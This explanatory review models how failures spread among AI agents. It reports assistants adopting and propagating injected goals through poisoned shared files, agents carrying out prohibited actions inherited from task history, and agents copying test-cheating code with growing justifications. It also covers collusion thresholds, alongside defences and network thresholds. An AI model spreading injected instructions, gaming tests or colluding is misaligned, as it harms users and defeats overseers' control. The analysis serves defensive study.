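Across the 12 runs with 30 assistants, *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that 53% of compromised assistants compromised no others, while the most active 20% caused 69% of transmissions. Chance alone would produce a similarly uneven pattern. Each case in these runs led to about 0.9 others on average, and at that rate the two-state model predicts that 53% of compromised agents infect no one and the top 20% cause about 67% of transmissions, because some happen to stay compromised longer or meet more clean agents.

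The extreme cases are harder to explain by chance. Three assistants directly compromised 19, 16 and 12 others. Under the two-state model, only about one agent in 8,000 would compromise 12 or more, and there were only 318 compromised assistants in all. The pattern also varied between language models. No assistant running GPT-5.6 Luna compromised more than three others.

Each of those three heavy spreaders was the most widely read assistant in its run. Being widely read did not make assistants easier to compromise. Among those with at least five turns, 93% of the well-connected assistants and 92% of the rest eventually adopted the goal. To find likely heavy spreaders, an operator should therefore check whose files the most people read, because testing each assistant's resistance would not identify them.

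A single file can account for most of the assistants that a heavy spreader compromises. In one DeepSeek-V4-Pro run, a file from step 5 directly compromised 14 assistants over the next 41 steps. Including the assistants that those 14 went on to compromise, the file led to 22 of the run's 30 cases.

A poisoned file also remains available to others after one reader resists it. In another run, the first assistant to open such a file never adopted the goal, but three others read it later, and they and their successors made up 25 of the 28 cases. A model of assistants that share documents therefore needs a separate removal rate for files.

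### Stopping adoption

Assistants in the file-sharing experiments had to save the instructions in memory before they could pass them on, so a defender can intervene at that step. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested a commercial classifier that checks an assistant's list of memories for injected instructions. It flagged all 104 compromised lists and none of 104 ordinary ones.

The classifier also flagged all 24 lists to which the researchers had added legitimate instructions, such as a user's request to confirm the total before ordering. An assistant with this filter would lose its user's standing instructions. When the researchers instead asked the classifier whether the instructions seemed to come from someone other than the user, it flagged only 4 of these 24 lists and still caught all 104 compromised ones.

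The filter missed most false beliefs planted without instructions (four of five under the original question). It should therefore be better at stopping the spread than at keeping an assistant's memory accurate. The researchers scored memories from finished runs and did not rerun the simulations with the filter on, so its effect on the number of new cases is unknown. They also did not search for attacks that evade it.

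A warning can work without extra software. Papadopoulos and colleagues stopped the action instructions from spreading by adding a short paragraph to agents' identity files, telling them to be wary of ideas that come with a request to pass them on. They tried more than 150 new messages against warned copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, and none got past the first recipient. Some warned agents persuaded the carrier to delete the material from its own files, so removal can also pass between agents. The protection probably depends on the messages having to include an open request to spread them. It might do little against reward hacking, where an agent can copy a teammate's code that contains no such request.

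The timing of a warning against cheating mattered. When an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents still cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, and 82% did if the record already marked it as accepted. In the networks of 256 agents, cheating was held to 12% after three rounds when honest agents gave warnings, compared with 30% when they stayed silent.

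### Why a high one-step rate does not fix R0

The four main experiments measured different things, and their percentages are easy to confuse:

| Experiment | What passed | Channel | How far it was followed | One-step result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RogueHandoff-20 (Wu and colleagues) | A prohibited action in progress | Inherited task history | One handoff | 40–95% carried it out |
| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | A planted goal with instructions to spread it | Files that users exchange | Up to eight hops | 69–100% adopted it after reading it |
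| Reward hacking (Vaid) | A way of cheating on a test | Shared code | One step in most tests, four rounds in networks | 94% cheated after seeing an accepted cheat |
| *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos and colleagues) | An idea or an action | Messages, then the agent's own files | Up to ten handovers | About 50% per meeting for later carriers of action instructions |

If a company's agents adopt inherited tasks in 85% of cases, as DeepSeek-V4-Flash did, but each compromised session hands work to only one other before it ends, R0 is at most 0.85 and the failure dies out. If they adopt them in 40% of cases, as GLM-5.3-Flash did, and each session hands work to three others, R0 could be as high as 1.2 and the failure can grow. R0 would reach these values only if every agent that carries out the harmful action also passes it on, which RogueHandoff-20 did not test.

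The file-sharing results show the same gap in measured data. Kimi-K2.6 assistants adopted the goal less often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro assistants (76% compared with 100%), but each early case among them led to more new ones on average. Much of that higher average comes from one widely read assistant, and testing a single assistant could not have shown who its readers would be.

Filters between agents can also raise or lower R0 while adoption stays the same. Hu and colleagues analyse a chain in which each agent sees k solutions that passed the tests, drawn at random from the previous generation. Let a be the chance that an agent copies a cheat when exactly one of the k solutions contains it, and u the chance that an agent solves the problem honestly when none does. If a small share x of passing solutions are cheats, an agent sees one with probability of about kx. The next generation then contains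 about kxa cheats for every u honest solutions, so the share of cheats is multiplied by

k·a/u

at each step. With k = 5 and a = 10%, cheats die out on easy tasks, where u is 80% and the factor is 0.63. On hard tasks where u is 30%, the factor is 1.67 and they spread. The agents are no more willing to copy in the second case. They simply produce fewer honest solutions to compete with the cheats.

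The experiments fit this account. On the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats as code passed down the chain. On tasks that a clean agent solved at most half the time, cheating persisted in several chains after the original source was gone. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, the cheat that stopped the program early became substantially more common along the chain, so a rate measured at the first handover would have understated the later rates. The justifications that these agents wrote into the code also grew more frequent and more persuasive.

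## Why can a population stay in a failed state after the cause has gone?

In the two-state model, a temporary lapse in cleaning has no lasting effect. But when it takes several failed peers to make one agent fail, a temporary push can move a population into a failed state that lasts after the push ends.

Sociologists distinguish simple contagion, where one contact can be enough, from complex contagion, where an agent needs reinforcement from several peers. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) applies this distinction to language models. The two types have different adoption curves, which plot the chance that an agent takes up a belief or behaviour against the number of peers that already show it. The curve for simple contagion rises from the first peer, while the curve for complex contagion is S-shaped, because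 one or two peers have little effect and the next few raise the chance most. Cheating in Vaid's coding teams was closer to simple contagion, since one accepted example was usually enough.

### Two resting levels under the same conditions

The two-state model needs only one change to become a model of complex contagion. Suppose an attempt to compromise an agent succeeds only if a second agent, picked at random, is also compromised and backs up the message. That has probability c, so new compromises raise the share by b·c²(1 − c) per hour instead of b·c(1 − c):

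dc/dt = b·c²(1 − c) − g·c

The next table compares the two versions for a million agents with b = 0.4 and g = 0.075 per hour, so cleaning is slightly slower than in the running example.

| Compromised agents | Net change per hour, simple contagion | Net change per hour, complex contagion |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | +3,210 | −710 |
| 100,000 | +28,500 | −3,900 |
| 250,000 | +56,250 | 0 |
| 500,000 | +62,500 | +12,500 |
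| 750,000 | +18,750 | 0 |
| 900,000 | −31,500 | −35,100 |

Under complex contagion, an outbreak of 100,000 agents dies out by itself, but an outbreak of 300,000 grows and settles at 750,000. The population is stable with either 0% or 75% of its agents affected, and the unstable equilibrium at 25% is the tipping point between them. This is called bistability, and the level the population settles at depends on where it started.

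The nonzero equilibria are c = ½ ± √(¼ − g/b). As the operator cleans faster, the lower one (the tipping point) rises and the higher one (the failed level) falls. They meet at 50% when g = b/4, which is 0.1 per hour here, and neither exists if cleaning is any faster. The point where they meet is called a fold, or saddle-node bifurcation. Under simple contagion, faster cleaning lowered the resting level smoothly to zero, but here the resting level drops from 50% to zero as soon as g passes the fold.

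Suppose outside attackers also compromise each susceptible agent at a rate α, as in the hackathon model. With g back at 0.075, weak attacks keep up to about 12% of the agents compromised. When α passes roughly 0.0045 per hour, or one successful attack per agent every nine days, the low resting level disappears and the compromised share climbs to 76%. If the attacks then stop altogether, the share falls only to 75% instead of returning to the low level, an effect called hysteresis.

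One advantage of complex contagion for the operator is that a temporary clean-up can have a permanent effect. If the operator cuts the share from 75% to 20%, the remaining cases disappear at the ordinary cleaning rate, but if the cut only reaches 30%, the share climbs back. Doubling g for about 20 hours would also be enough. Under simple contagion at these rates, a few missed agents could restart the whole outbreak.

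### Conformity in groups of 50

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) looked for this structure in real language models. They gave each of 50 copies of a model one of two opposing opinions, such as "pro-immigration" and "anti-immigration" or "cats" and "dogs". At each step, a program picked one agent at random, showed it a shuffled list of the other agents' opinions and asked it to choose one of the two opinions to support. The agents had no memory, even of their own last answer. The study covers nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

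Write m for the balance of opinion, which is 1 when everyone supports opinion A, −1 when everyone supports B, and 0 when the group is evenly split. For almost all models and pairs, the chance that an agent picked A followed the same S-shaped curve:

P(A) = ½{1 + tanh[J(m + h)]}

The function tanh is a standard one that rises from −1 to 1. The bias h is positive if the model leans towards A. J is the strength of conformity, which De Marzo and colleagues call β. It is also the slope of the adoption curve at its steepest point, so with J = 2, one extra percentage point of peers choosing A can raise an agent's chance of picking A by two points.

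If an answer of A counts as +1 and B as −1, the average answer is P(A) − P(B), or tanh[J(m + h)]. The group is at rest when the average answer equals the current balance:

m = tanh[J(m + h)]

On a graph, the solutions are the points where the S-shaped curve crosses the diagonal. If J is 1 or less, the curve is nowhere steeper than the diagonal, so they cross only once. If J is greater than 1 and the bias is small, they cross three times. The outer two crossings are stable equilibria, and the middle one is the tipping point between them.

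A stronger bias shifts the curve sideways until two of the crossings merge, which is the fold. There the curve only touches the diagonal, so both have a slope of 1. The slope of tanh[J(m + h)] is J(1 − tanh²[J(m + h)]), and at an equilibrium the tanh equals m, so J(1 − m²) = 1 and m = ±√(1 − 1/J). For a model that leans towards A, the equilibrium at risk is the one on B's side, with the minus sign. Putting that value back into the equation gives the largest bias at which a group can still get stuck on the opinion it disfavours:

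h_c = √(1 − 1/J) − artanh(√(1 − 1/J))/J

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The last column of the table translates h_c into the share of peers that have to disagree with an agent before it is equally likely to pick either opinion.

| Conformity J | Largest bias that allows lock-in, h_c | Disagreement that makes such an agent undecided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 57% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 63% |
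| 3 | 0.43 | 72% |
| 5 | 0.61 | 80% |

If J is 2, the group can't get stuck on the option its agents don't prefer as long as each agent keeps to its own preference until more than 63% of the others disagree.

In an invented model with J = 2 and a mild bias of h = 0.1 toward A, an agent that sees an even split picks A 60% of the time, and a group that starts evenly split ends up 99% for A. But if fewer than 40% of the agents support A at the start, support falls to about 3.5% and stays there. A developer who tested the agents one at a time would find only the mild preference for A.

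More than 60% of the measured opinion pairs were in the bistable region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. Smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B conformed less and had fewer such pairs. To test the predicted boundary of the region, De Marzo and colleagues took 20 random pairs per model and started ten groups with 95% of the agents on the disfavoured side. The boundary correctly separated the pairs on which groups stayed on that side from those on which they moved back.

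Researchers also tested the effect of temporary pressure. Evenly split groups of Gemma 3 27B agents consistently moved towards "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". The researchers then added 35 stubborn agents that always answered "biological sex classification". The 50 ordinary agents switched to that opinion and kept it after the stubborn agents were removed. For renewable versus non-renewable energy, a pair outside the bistable region, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

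The same equation predicts how many stubborn agents are needed to tip a group, because ordinary agents respond to the whole list they see, including the stubborn ones. In the invented example, 15 stubborn agents for B would tip a group of 50 away from A. Once those 15 had left, waiting would achieve very little, but six stubborn agents for A would be enough to tip the group back, because its own bias would now help them.

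De Marzo and colleagues report that predicted and measured tipping points agreed well across models. But they allowed only 50 steps after each change in the number of stubborn agents. If each step updates one agent, as they describe for the basic simulation, more than a third of the agents would not have answered within those 50 steps. The group would then lag behind the changes, making the hysteresis look larger than it is. The groups that stayed on the disfavoured side without any stubborn agents are better evidence of lock-in.

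De Marzo and colleagues use "collective misalignment" for the locked state, in which a group holds the opposite opinion from the one it would reach if it started evenly split. The opinion need not be harmful, since the 100 pairs include pizza against pasta.

### Adopting a belief and giving it up

Real agents often know what they already believe, which may make them slower to change. Banerjee and Moghaddas therefore measured two curves, one for adopting a claim and one for keeping it. They mainly tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using forecasts such as "Tomorrow it will be 22°C in Boston" as claims. They told an agent how many of its ten peers accepted the claim, then used the model's output probabilities to measure how likely it was to answer ADOPT rather than DECLINE, or MAINTAIN rather than ABANDON if it already held the belief.

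The adoption curve was S-shaped, and less plausible forecasts needed support from more peers. With a second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, the chance of adoption reached 50% at 2.1 peers for a forecast of 22°C, 5.2 for 35°C and 9.9 for 45°C. The number needed also depended on who the peers were, as Qwen agents accepted a plausible forecast from three professional meteorologists but needed 9.4 peers if they were known for spreading rumours.

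In the next experiment, 30 agents were connected in a network, and 15% of them started as believers. Very plausible forecasts spread to nearly all the agents, and very implausible ones spread to few. For forecasts in between, the distribution of outcomes had two peaks, so the same forecast under the same conditions spread to most agents in some groups but stalled in others. This is consistent with bistability but doesn't prove it, because agents in these runs could adopt a belief but not abandon it. A low final level of belief therefore shows only that the spread had stalled by the last step, not that the level was stable.

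A further experiment also let agents abandon beliefs. Banerjee and Moghaddas raised the share of permanent believers in steps from zero to 40%, then lowered it back to zero. Establishing a belief took a substantial share of permanent believers, but once every agent held it, they all kept it even after the last permanent believer was gone. The gap between the rising and falling results was almost four times as large for a forecast of 45°C as for one of 22°C, because the implausible 45°C forecast was much harder to establish but no easier to remove.

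The result held for Mistral and for a second kind of claim, about commuting times. For Mistral and the plausible temperature, the gap was zero because the agents adopted the belief so readily that the group was already at full adoption with almost no pressure. The zero gap therefore doesn't show that the belief was easy to remove.

The case is weaker because the researchers wrote some of the threshold behaviour into the prompt. They described the agents as people who tend to accept a claim if enough trusted peers do, unless it is clearly false. When the prompt described the agents as sceptical instead, no number of peers could persuade them. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because De Marzo and colleagues found S-shaped curves without telling agents to follow others. But the result with sceptical agents shows that an operator can shift the curve a long way by changing a few sentences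 of the prompt.

### When chance decides

The equations above describe averages, but in a small group a few early choices can pull the outcome away from the average. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) measures how large a group has to be before chance stops mattering. Agents met in random pairs, and each picked one of two words. Each agent gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each could see a record of its last five meetings. To simulate very large groups, the researchers recorded a model's probabilities of choosing each word once for every possible memory, then drew the agents' choices from those probabilities.

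For one pair of words, groups of GPT-4o agents settled on the same one of the two words in 63% of runs at the smallest of four group sizes, and in 72%, 98% and 100% of runs at the larger sizes. In small groups, whichever word gained an early lead quickly filled most agents' memories. In large groups, early luck averaged out, and the groups that reached agreement always chose the same word. The group size at which this happened ranged from two agents for one combination of model and words to about 10,000 for another.

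With Llama 3.1 70B, individual agents leaned towards one word of a pair, but groups of six or more leaned towards the other. A pilot test with a handful of agents can therefore be misleading about how thousands will behave in deployment, even when every agent runs on the same model.

Large groups can become locked in even when their outcome is predictable. Flint and colleagues analysed the limit of infinitely many agents and found that, in some cases, agreement on either word was stable. Large groups always reached the same word because they all started with empty memories, which put them on the same side of the tipping point. If an attacker had already moved a large group to the other word, the group could stay there.

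Larger groups are also less likely to leave a failed state by chance. In the invented example with J = 2 and h = 0.1, random choices will eventually move a group of 50 agents from B back to A, but the formula gives an average wait about 2,600 times as long for a group of 100. De Marzo and colleagues found that as group size increased from 20 to 500 agents, conformity stayed the same or rose slightly while bias tended to shrink, which would make larger groups more prone to lock-in.

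### From one-word answers to working agents

In all three studies, the agents gave one-word or one-phrase answers and had almost no information except what others had chosen, so following the majority was reasonable. The finance assistant from the opening example, however, could look up the real approval policy. None of these experiments shows whether access to such evidence would flatten the adoption curve enough to remove the second equilibrium.

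The models are also old or small. Banerjee and Moghaddas used models with three and seven billion parameters. De Marzo and colleagues included small commercial models from 2025, with reasoning turned off or minimized. They expect the problem to grow as models become more capable, because larger models follow the majority more closely. In their comparison of three model families, the larger model did conform more on most opinion pairs, but the effect was strong in only one family. Bias matters as well as conformity, and the larger model had slightly stronger biases in two of the three families. The trend is too weak to support predictions about current models.

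De Marzo and colleagues found the same S-shape with five versions of the prompt and three settings of the randomness in the model's output. However, changing the prompt moved some opinion pairs across the boundary, so an operator who measures J and h with one prompt can't assume that the values hold for another.

Memory could make it harder or easier for a population to leave a failed state. Agents that save a belief to their files, as some did in Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments, may keep it even when their peers don't. An agent that has also saved the original evidence might be the first to change back. Flint and colleagues' agents remembered five meetings, which is far less than a deployed assistant stores.

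The main weakness of this evidence is that the studies measured opinions, not harmful actions. Vaid's cheating results suggest that at least one harmful behaviour needs very little reinforcement to spread. If most failures spread that way, the two-state model, which has no lock-in, describes them better. The studies give good evidence, across several model families and three different tasks, that conformity can cause lock-in, but nobody has measured how often this would affect agents doing real work.

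### Overload that sustains itself

A population can also get stuck without any agent adopting a bad belief. In *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) describe outages in which a trigger pushes a system into a bad state and a feedback loop keeps it there after the trigger has gone. As Brooker (2021) notes in a commentary, they regard the loop as the root cause because many triggers can lead to the same failed state.

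The best-known feedback loop is caused by retries. A short surge fills a server's queue, so clients wait past their time limit, give up and send their requests again. The server keeps processing the abandoned requests while the repeated ones make the queue longer, so the next clients time out too. The server is fully busy, but almost every answer arrives after the client has given up.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, reproduced this on a server running a language model. Requests arrived at 60% of the server's capacity, except during a 107-second surge at 270%. Clients gave up on an attempt after two minutes and tried each request up to four times. The load is 60% of capacity when answers arrive in time, but 240% when every attempt times out, so attempts keep timing out. Both states sustain themselves, so this too is bistability. By the same arithmetic, if clients make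 four attempts and the server finishes abandoned work, it can stay down whenever new requests arrive at more than 25% of its capacity.

When clients did not retry, service returned eight to nine minutes after the surge on the main test model. With retries, the server delivered no answers to requests that arrived in the 12 minutes after the surge. Making the server drop abandoned requests never restored service, and only 12–38% of later requests got an answer. Most of the retries that the server started had less than half a second left before their time limit, so it kept starting work that it soon had to drop.

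Two other measures did restore service. Refusing most retries worked, but many requests from the surge went unanswered. Attaching each retry to the work already in progress for the same request delivered every answer, though some were late.

AI agents can create a feedback loop even without retries. Each time an agent calls its model, it resends the whole conversation so far. As long as the cache has room, the server keeps its earlier calculations there and processes only the new text. If too many agents are active, the server discards some of these calculations and has to redo them. This slows the calls, so agents take longer to finish. As new agents keep arriving, more are active at once, which leaves even less room in the cache for each.

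Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, demonstrated this on real hardware by replaying 216 recorded agent sessions. The server easily handled the normal rate of 3.3 new sessions per minute. A ten-minute surge that raised this rate by a third caused a slowdown that cleared within 20 minutes. When the surge instead doubled the rate, useful output over the next hour fell to 17 sessions, compared with 138 without a surge. The share of text the server could take from its cache dropped from 95% to 27%. The standard gauges had given little warning, since the server was using only a twelfth of its prompt-processing capacity before the surge.

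In another test, Lu and colleagues used a burst of short sessions and compared two ways of ending it. When they terminated the leftover burst sessions, service recovered within two minutes. When they let those sessions finish, ordinary sessions piled up and kept piling up after the last burst session had gone. About 40 minutes later, there were 2.4 times as many ordinary sessions as in a run without a burst.

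Their model of this has the same structure as the one for complex contagion. If N is the number of active sessions, λ the rate at which new ones arrive and D(N) the rate at which sessions finish, then

dN/dt = λ − D(N)

The completion rate D(N) first rises with the number of active sessions N, because more sessions are finishing, and then falls once the cache overflows. A moderate arrival rate λ therefore equals D(N) at two values of N. The lower value is stable, and the higher one is an unstable tipping point. Raising λ brings the two closer together, so a smaller surge can tip the system, until they merge in a fold at the peak of D(N). Above the tipping point there is no other stable level, so the backlog keeps growing.

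An overloaded server can recover only if sessions arrive more slowly than the low rate at which it still finishes them. Lu and colleagues simulated a larger server with sessions arriving at half the rate that would overload it permanently, then quadrupled arrivals for ten minutes. Without extra cache memory, the server recovered when arrivals then fell to a tenth of the overload rate, but not when they fell only to a fifth. The server had handled all of its normal traffic before the surge, but an operator would have had to turn away somewhere between 60% and 80% of that traffic for it to recover.

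*FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in services that call several model providers, describes how agents can also keep each other locked out of a provider. After a brief outage, they all wait the same fixed time and retry at once, which uses up the provider's request limit and makes them all fail again. The catalogue recommends that agents wait longer after each failure and vary the wait at random. Its evidence comes from stress tests that its compilers ran themselves.

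Outside the laboratory the evidence is thinner. GitHub (2026) reported that its Copilot coding agent had four waves of delays on 9 April 2026, with waits of up to 54 minutes for a new session instead of the usual 15 to 40 seconds. A bug had applied one installation's rate limit to all users, and a surge of traffic from a software update made the delays worse. In a later statement quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, GitHub also listed deepening queues and retries that amplify traffic among the problems of running at its scale. The conditions for a self-sustaining overload were therefore present, but this evidence doesn't show that the April incident was one. Showing that would require a record of the service staying down after the bug was gone and traffic had returned to a level it had handled before.

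## How does the pattern of connections change the threshold?

The thresholds so far mostly assume that any agent can reach any other. In practice, an agent reads messages from a few other agents and files from a few folders. With the same number of links, a failure can spread easily or with difficulty, depending on how the links are arranged.

### The eigenvalue threshold

Let β be the rate at which a compromised agent passes the failure along one link to a susceptible neighbour. An agent with d susceptible neighbours then has a transmission rate b of dβ. The contact matrix A records the links: its entry A_ij is 1 if agent i reads what agent j writes, and 0 otherwise. If x_i is the probability that agent i is compromised, then

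dx_i/dt = β(1 − x_i)·Σ_j A_ij·x_j − g·x_i

The sum is the expected number of compromised agents that agent i reads. While the outbreak is small, 1 − x_i is close to one, which leaves a linear equation for the whole list of probabilities x:

dx/dt = βAx − gx

An eigenvector of A is a pattern of probabilities that A multiplies by a single number, the eigenvalue, without changing its proportions. A pattern with eigenvalue λ grows at the rate βλ − g, so the largest eigenvalue decides the matter. A small outbreak grows if

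β/g > 1/λ

The review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) derives the condition this way. If all N agents are linked to one another, λ is N − 1 and the condition becomes the familiar b > g.

The next table compares four ways to connect 100 agents. The last column uses β = 0.02 and g = 0.1 per hour. An outbreak can grow if the value in that column is above one.

| Layout | Links | λ | Approximate threshold for β/g | λβ/g |
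|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, two neighbours each | 100 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| Random, three neighbours each | 150 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.6 |
| One hub and 99 spokes | 99 | 9.95 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| Everyone linked to everyone | 4,950 | 99 | 0.01 | 19.8 |

The ring and the hub-and-spoke team have almost the same number of links, and in both a compromised agent makes about 0.4 attempts on average before someone cleans it. But in the hub-and-spoke team, a compromised hub makes about 20 attempts and a compromised spoke makes 0.2. The failure can pass from the hub to the spokes and back, so one compromise of the hub leads to about four more (20 × 0.2). The coders and reviewers in the earlier example sustained a failure in the same way.

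Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2010) solve the hub-and-spoke equations for the resting level in *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks*. With the rates above, the hub is compromised 71% of the time and each spoke 12% of the time. Cleaning the hub rarely helps for long, because each compromised spoke has a one in six chance of passing the failure back to the hub before the spoke is cleaned. If 16 spokes are compromised when the operator cleans the hub, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them compromises it again.

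The direction of the links matters too. If the hub writes to the spokes but never reads from them, λ is zero. A compromised hub could still reach all 99 spokes, but the failure would spread no further. If the hub also reads from 25 of the spokes, λ is 5, the square root of the number of two-way links.

### How good is the approximation?

The derivation treats the states of neighbouring agents as independent, but they are correlated. An agent that has just caught the failure got it from a neighbour, so at least one of the agents it is linked to is already compromised. Cantwell and Moore (2025), in *Threshold and quasi-stationary distribution for the SIS model on networks*, show the size of the resulting error on a large random network with three links per agent. The eigenvalue formula gives a threshold of 0.33. Treating linked pairs exactly raises the estimate to 0.50, and simulations put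 the threshold at about 0.545. Even a ring has no known exact solution, and the error there is larger. The formula gives 0.5, while simulations of very long rings give about 1.65.

The true threshold is never below 1/λ, because correlations between neighbours can only waste attempts, so any error in using 1/λ is on the safe side. The review also gives an upper limit of (ln N + 1)/(g − βλ) on the average length of an outbreak below 1/λ, even if every agent starts out compromised. For the hub-and-spoke team with β cut from 0.02 to 0.005, that limit is about 112 hours.

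Above the threshold, the eigenvalue is a poor predictor of how long an outbreak lasts. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras point out that every outbreak in a finite population eventually dies out by chance, so a threshold there means a change from short to very long survival. Suppose λβ/g is 2 and g is 0.1 per hour. In a team of 100 where everyone is linked to everyone, a formula in the review gives an average survival time of more than 100,000 years. In the hub-and-spoke team, a rough calculation gives about five days, because the outbreak ends once the hub is clean and the spokes fail to compromise it again.

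### A few very connected agents

In a large population, the threshold depends on how much the number of links varies between agents, as well as on the average. Suppose 99% of agents have four links and 1% have 400. The average is about 8, and if every agent had that many links, the threshold would be 0.126. But failures travel along links, and links lead more often to well-connected agents. The agent at the end of a random link has about 203 links on average. In general this number is ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩, the average of the squared link count divided by the average link count. If agents are otherwise connected at random, the threshold is roughly the inverse of this number. Here that is 0.005, about 25 times lower than if all agents had the same number of links.

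*Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2001) examines an extreme case. In a scale-free network, the share of agents with k links falls as a power of k, slowly enough that a few agents have far more links than the rest. When the exponent is 3 or less, the mean of k², written ⟨k²⟩, grows without bound as the network grows. An infinite network therefore has no threshold, and a failure persists however rarely it spreads.

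They were trying to explain a puzzle in the records of 814 computer viruses. Boot-sector and macro viruses typically survived for about 14 months, although antivirus software was usually available within days or weeks, and yet they infected only a tiny fraction of machines. In the ordinary two-state model, that would require almost every surviving virus to sit just above the threshold. In a scale-free network it needs no such coincidence, because the resting level is tiny when transmission is weak. For a power of 3 and at least m links per agent, it is roughly

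2·e^(−g/(mβ))

With m = 3, a ratio β/g of 0.1 leaves about 7% of agents compromised, even though this is below the threshold of 0.167 for an even network with the same average of six links. At a ratio of 0.02, the formula gives about 0.1 compromised agents per million, so the failure would die out in a real population.

Any real deployment does have a threshold, because its population is finite and no agent can have more links than there are other agents. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks*, calculates its value. With a power of 3 and m = 3, the threshold in a million agents is about 0.048, less than a third of the value for an even network. With a power of 2.5, it is about a seventh of the even-network value for 10,000 agents and about 3% for a million. An operator who estimated the threshold from the average number of links would therefore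 get a value that is far too high.

The number of links the busiest agent has puts an upper limit on 1/λ. According to *Epidemic Threshold of Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible Model on Complex Networks* (2012), λ is at least the square root of that number and at most the number itself. If the busiest agent exchanges messages with 400 others, λ is at least 20 and 1/λ is at most 0.05, whatever the rest of the network looks like. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras argue that such a hub and its neighbours can keep a failure going by themselves and spread it to everyone else. Crossing 1/λ doesn't guarantee a widespread outbreak, though, since the failure can stay near the hub.

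This result holds only if the hub can catch the failure repeatedly and the links between agents last. A lasting patch prevents repeat failures. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras simulated permanent removal on networks where very large hubs were rare. The threshold was close to the 0.31 they expected from the spread of link counts, whereas using 1/λ would have given a threshold between 0.06 and 0.11. If agents change partners much faster than the failure spreads, the hub loses the neighbours that would compromise it again, and only the more extreme scale-free networks lose their threshold.

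### When each link gets one chance

Some failures have only one chance to cross a link, for instance when an agent hands each colleague a single piece of work. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) derives the threshold for a random network in which each agent has c links on average and each link transmits with probability q. Keep each link with probability q and delete the others. The agents still connected to the first case are the ones the failure reaches. This is called percolation, after the way water seeps through a porous material, and large outbreaks become possible when

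c·q > 1

Below that point, an outbreak reaches only a handful of agents, even in a very large population. With ten links per agent, q = 0.11 gives an 18% chance that the failure reaches about 18% of the population, and at q = 0.15 both figures are 58%. This is a mathematical result for an idealised network and doesn't use measurements of c or q from a deployed system.

*Critical Mass* (Jenkins, 2026), a workshop paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR, applies the same idea to collusion. Jenkins derives critical values of population size, network density and communication bandwidth above which coordinated malicious activity sustains itself, and describes the change as a sharp transition like percolation on a random graph. Jenkins also defines an R0 for corrupted behaviour that passes through networks of trust, and derives conditions under which one compromised agent brings down the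 system.

*Critical Mass* derives its thresholds mathematically and tests them in simulations with varied agent populations, network layouts and attacks. Agreement between the derived thresholds and the simulations is evidence that the mathematics describes the simulated agents correctly, but it can't show that deployed agents collude as the simulations assume. An operator would still have to measure how readily one agent recruits another.

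### Which networks of language models tip?

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when conformity rather than a single contact drives the spread. They reused the word game from an earlier study by Flint and colleagues, in which pairs of agents try to pick the same word. Instead of running the four language models live, they drew the agents' choices from probabilities recorded for that study, which made populations of up to 100,000 agents practical.

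The researchers compared a fully connected population with three sparser networks. In one, every agent had exactly four random neighbours. In the other two, every agent had at least four links, with averages of 4.8 and 8.6, and the network averaging 8.6 had pronounced hubs with up to 100 links. In the attack tests, 10,000 agents had already agreed on one word, and the researchers replaced some of them with committed agents that always used the other word. The critical share is the smallest share of committed agents that flipped the population in at least half of 200 runs.

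The committed agents' position in the network affected the threshold most. On the network with hubs, the median critical share was 2.6% when they took the best-connected positions, 16% when they sat at random and 35% when they took the least-connected positions. On the more even network, the corresponding figures were 6.4%, 12.8% and 15.4%. The order was the same in every condition, apart from ties. The critical share behind the 2.6% median varied widely between word pairs, with a mean of 9%, so some agreements held even when committed agents occupied the hubs.

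With committed agents placed at random, the effect of the network depended on the language model. These are the median shares needed to overturn the word that a fully connected population prefers:

| Model | Four neighbours each | Nearly even, average 4.8 | With hubs, average 8.6 | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | 13% | 15% | 17% |
| Phi-4 | 13% | 15% | 21% | 29% |
| QwQ-32B | 42% | 38% | 37% | 44% |
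| Llama 3.1 70B | 31% | 28% | 26% | 24% |

For GPT-4o and Phi-4, resistance was highest in the fully connected population and lowest in the sparsest network. QwQ-32B showed no clear trend in this case, but it followed the same order when the population started on the less preferred word. The order was reversed for Llama. A test on a fully connected population would therefore overstate the robustness of most of these models.

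The usual pattern probably arises because some ordinary agents happen to have many committed neighbours. If 15% of agents are committed and each agent has four fixed neighbours, about 11% of agents will by chance have at least two committed neighbours. In a fully connected population, about 15% of every agent's neighbours are committed. The study can't separate this explanation from others, because its networks differ in both the number of links and how evenly those links are distributed.

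Fixed neighbours also affected whether agents agreed at all. Given the words "young" and "old", fully connected Llama populations never settled on either, while the two more even sparse networks did in every run. When the researchers reshuffled the links before each meeting, the agents again failed to agree, so agreement depended on meeting the same neighbours repeatedly. The sparse networks were usually slower to settle, by up to 12 times.

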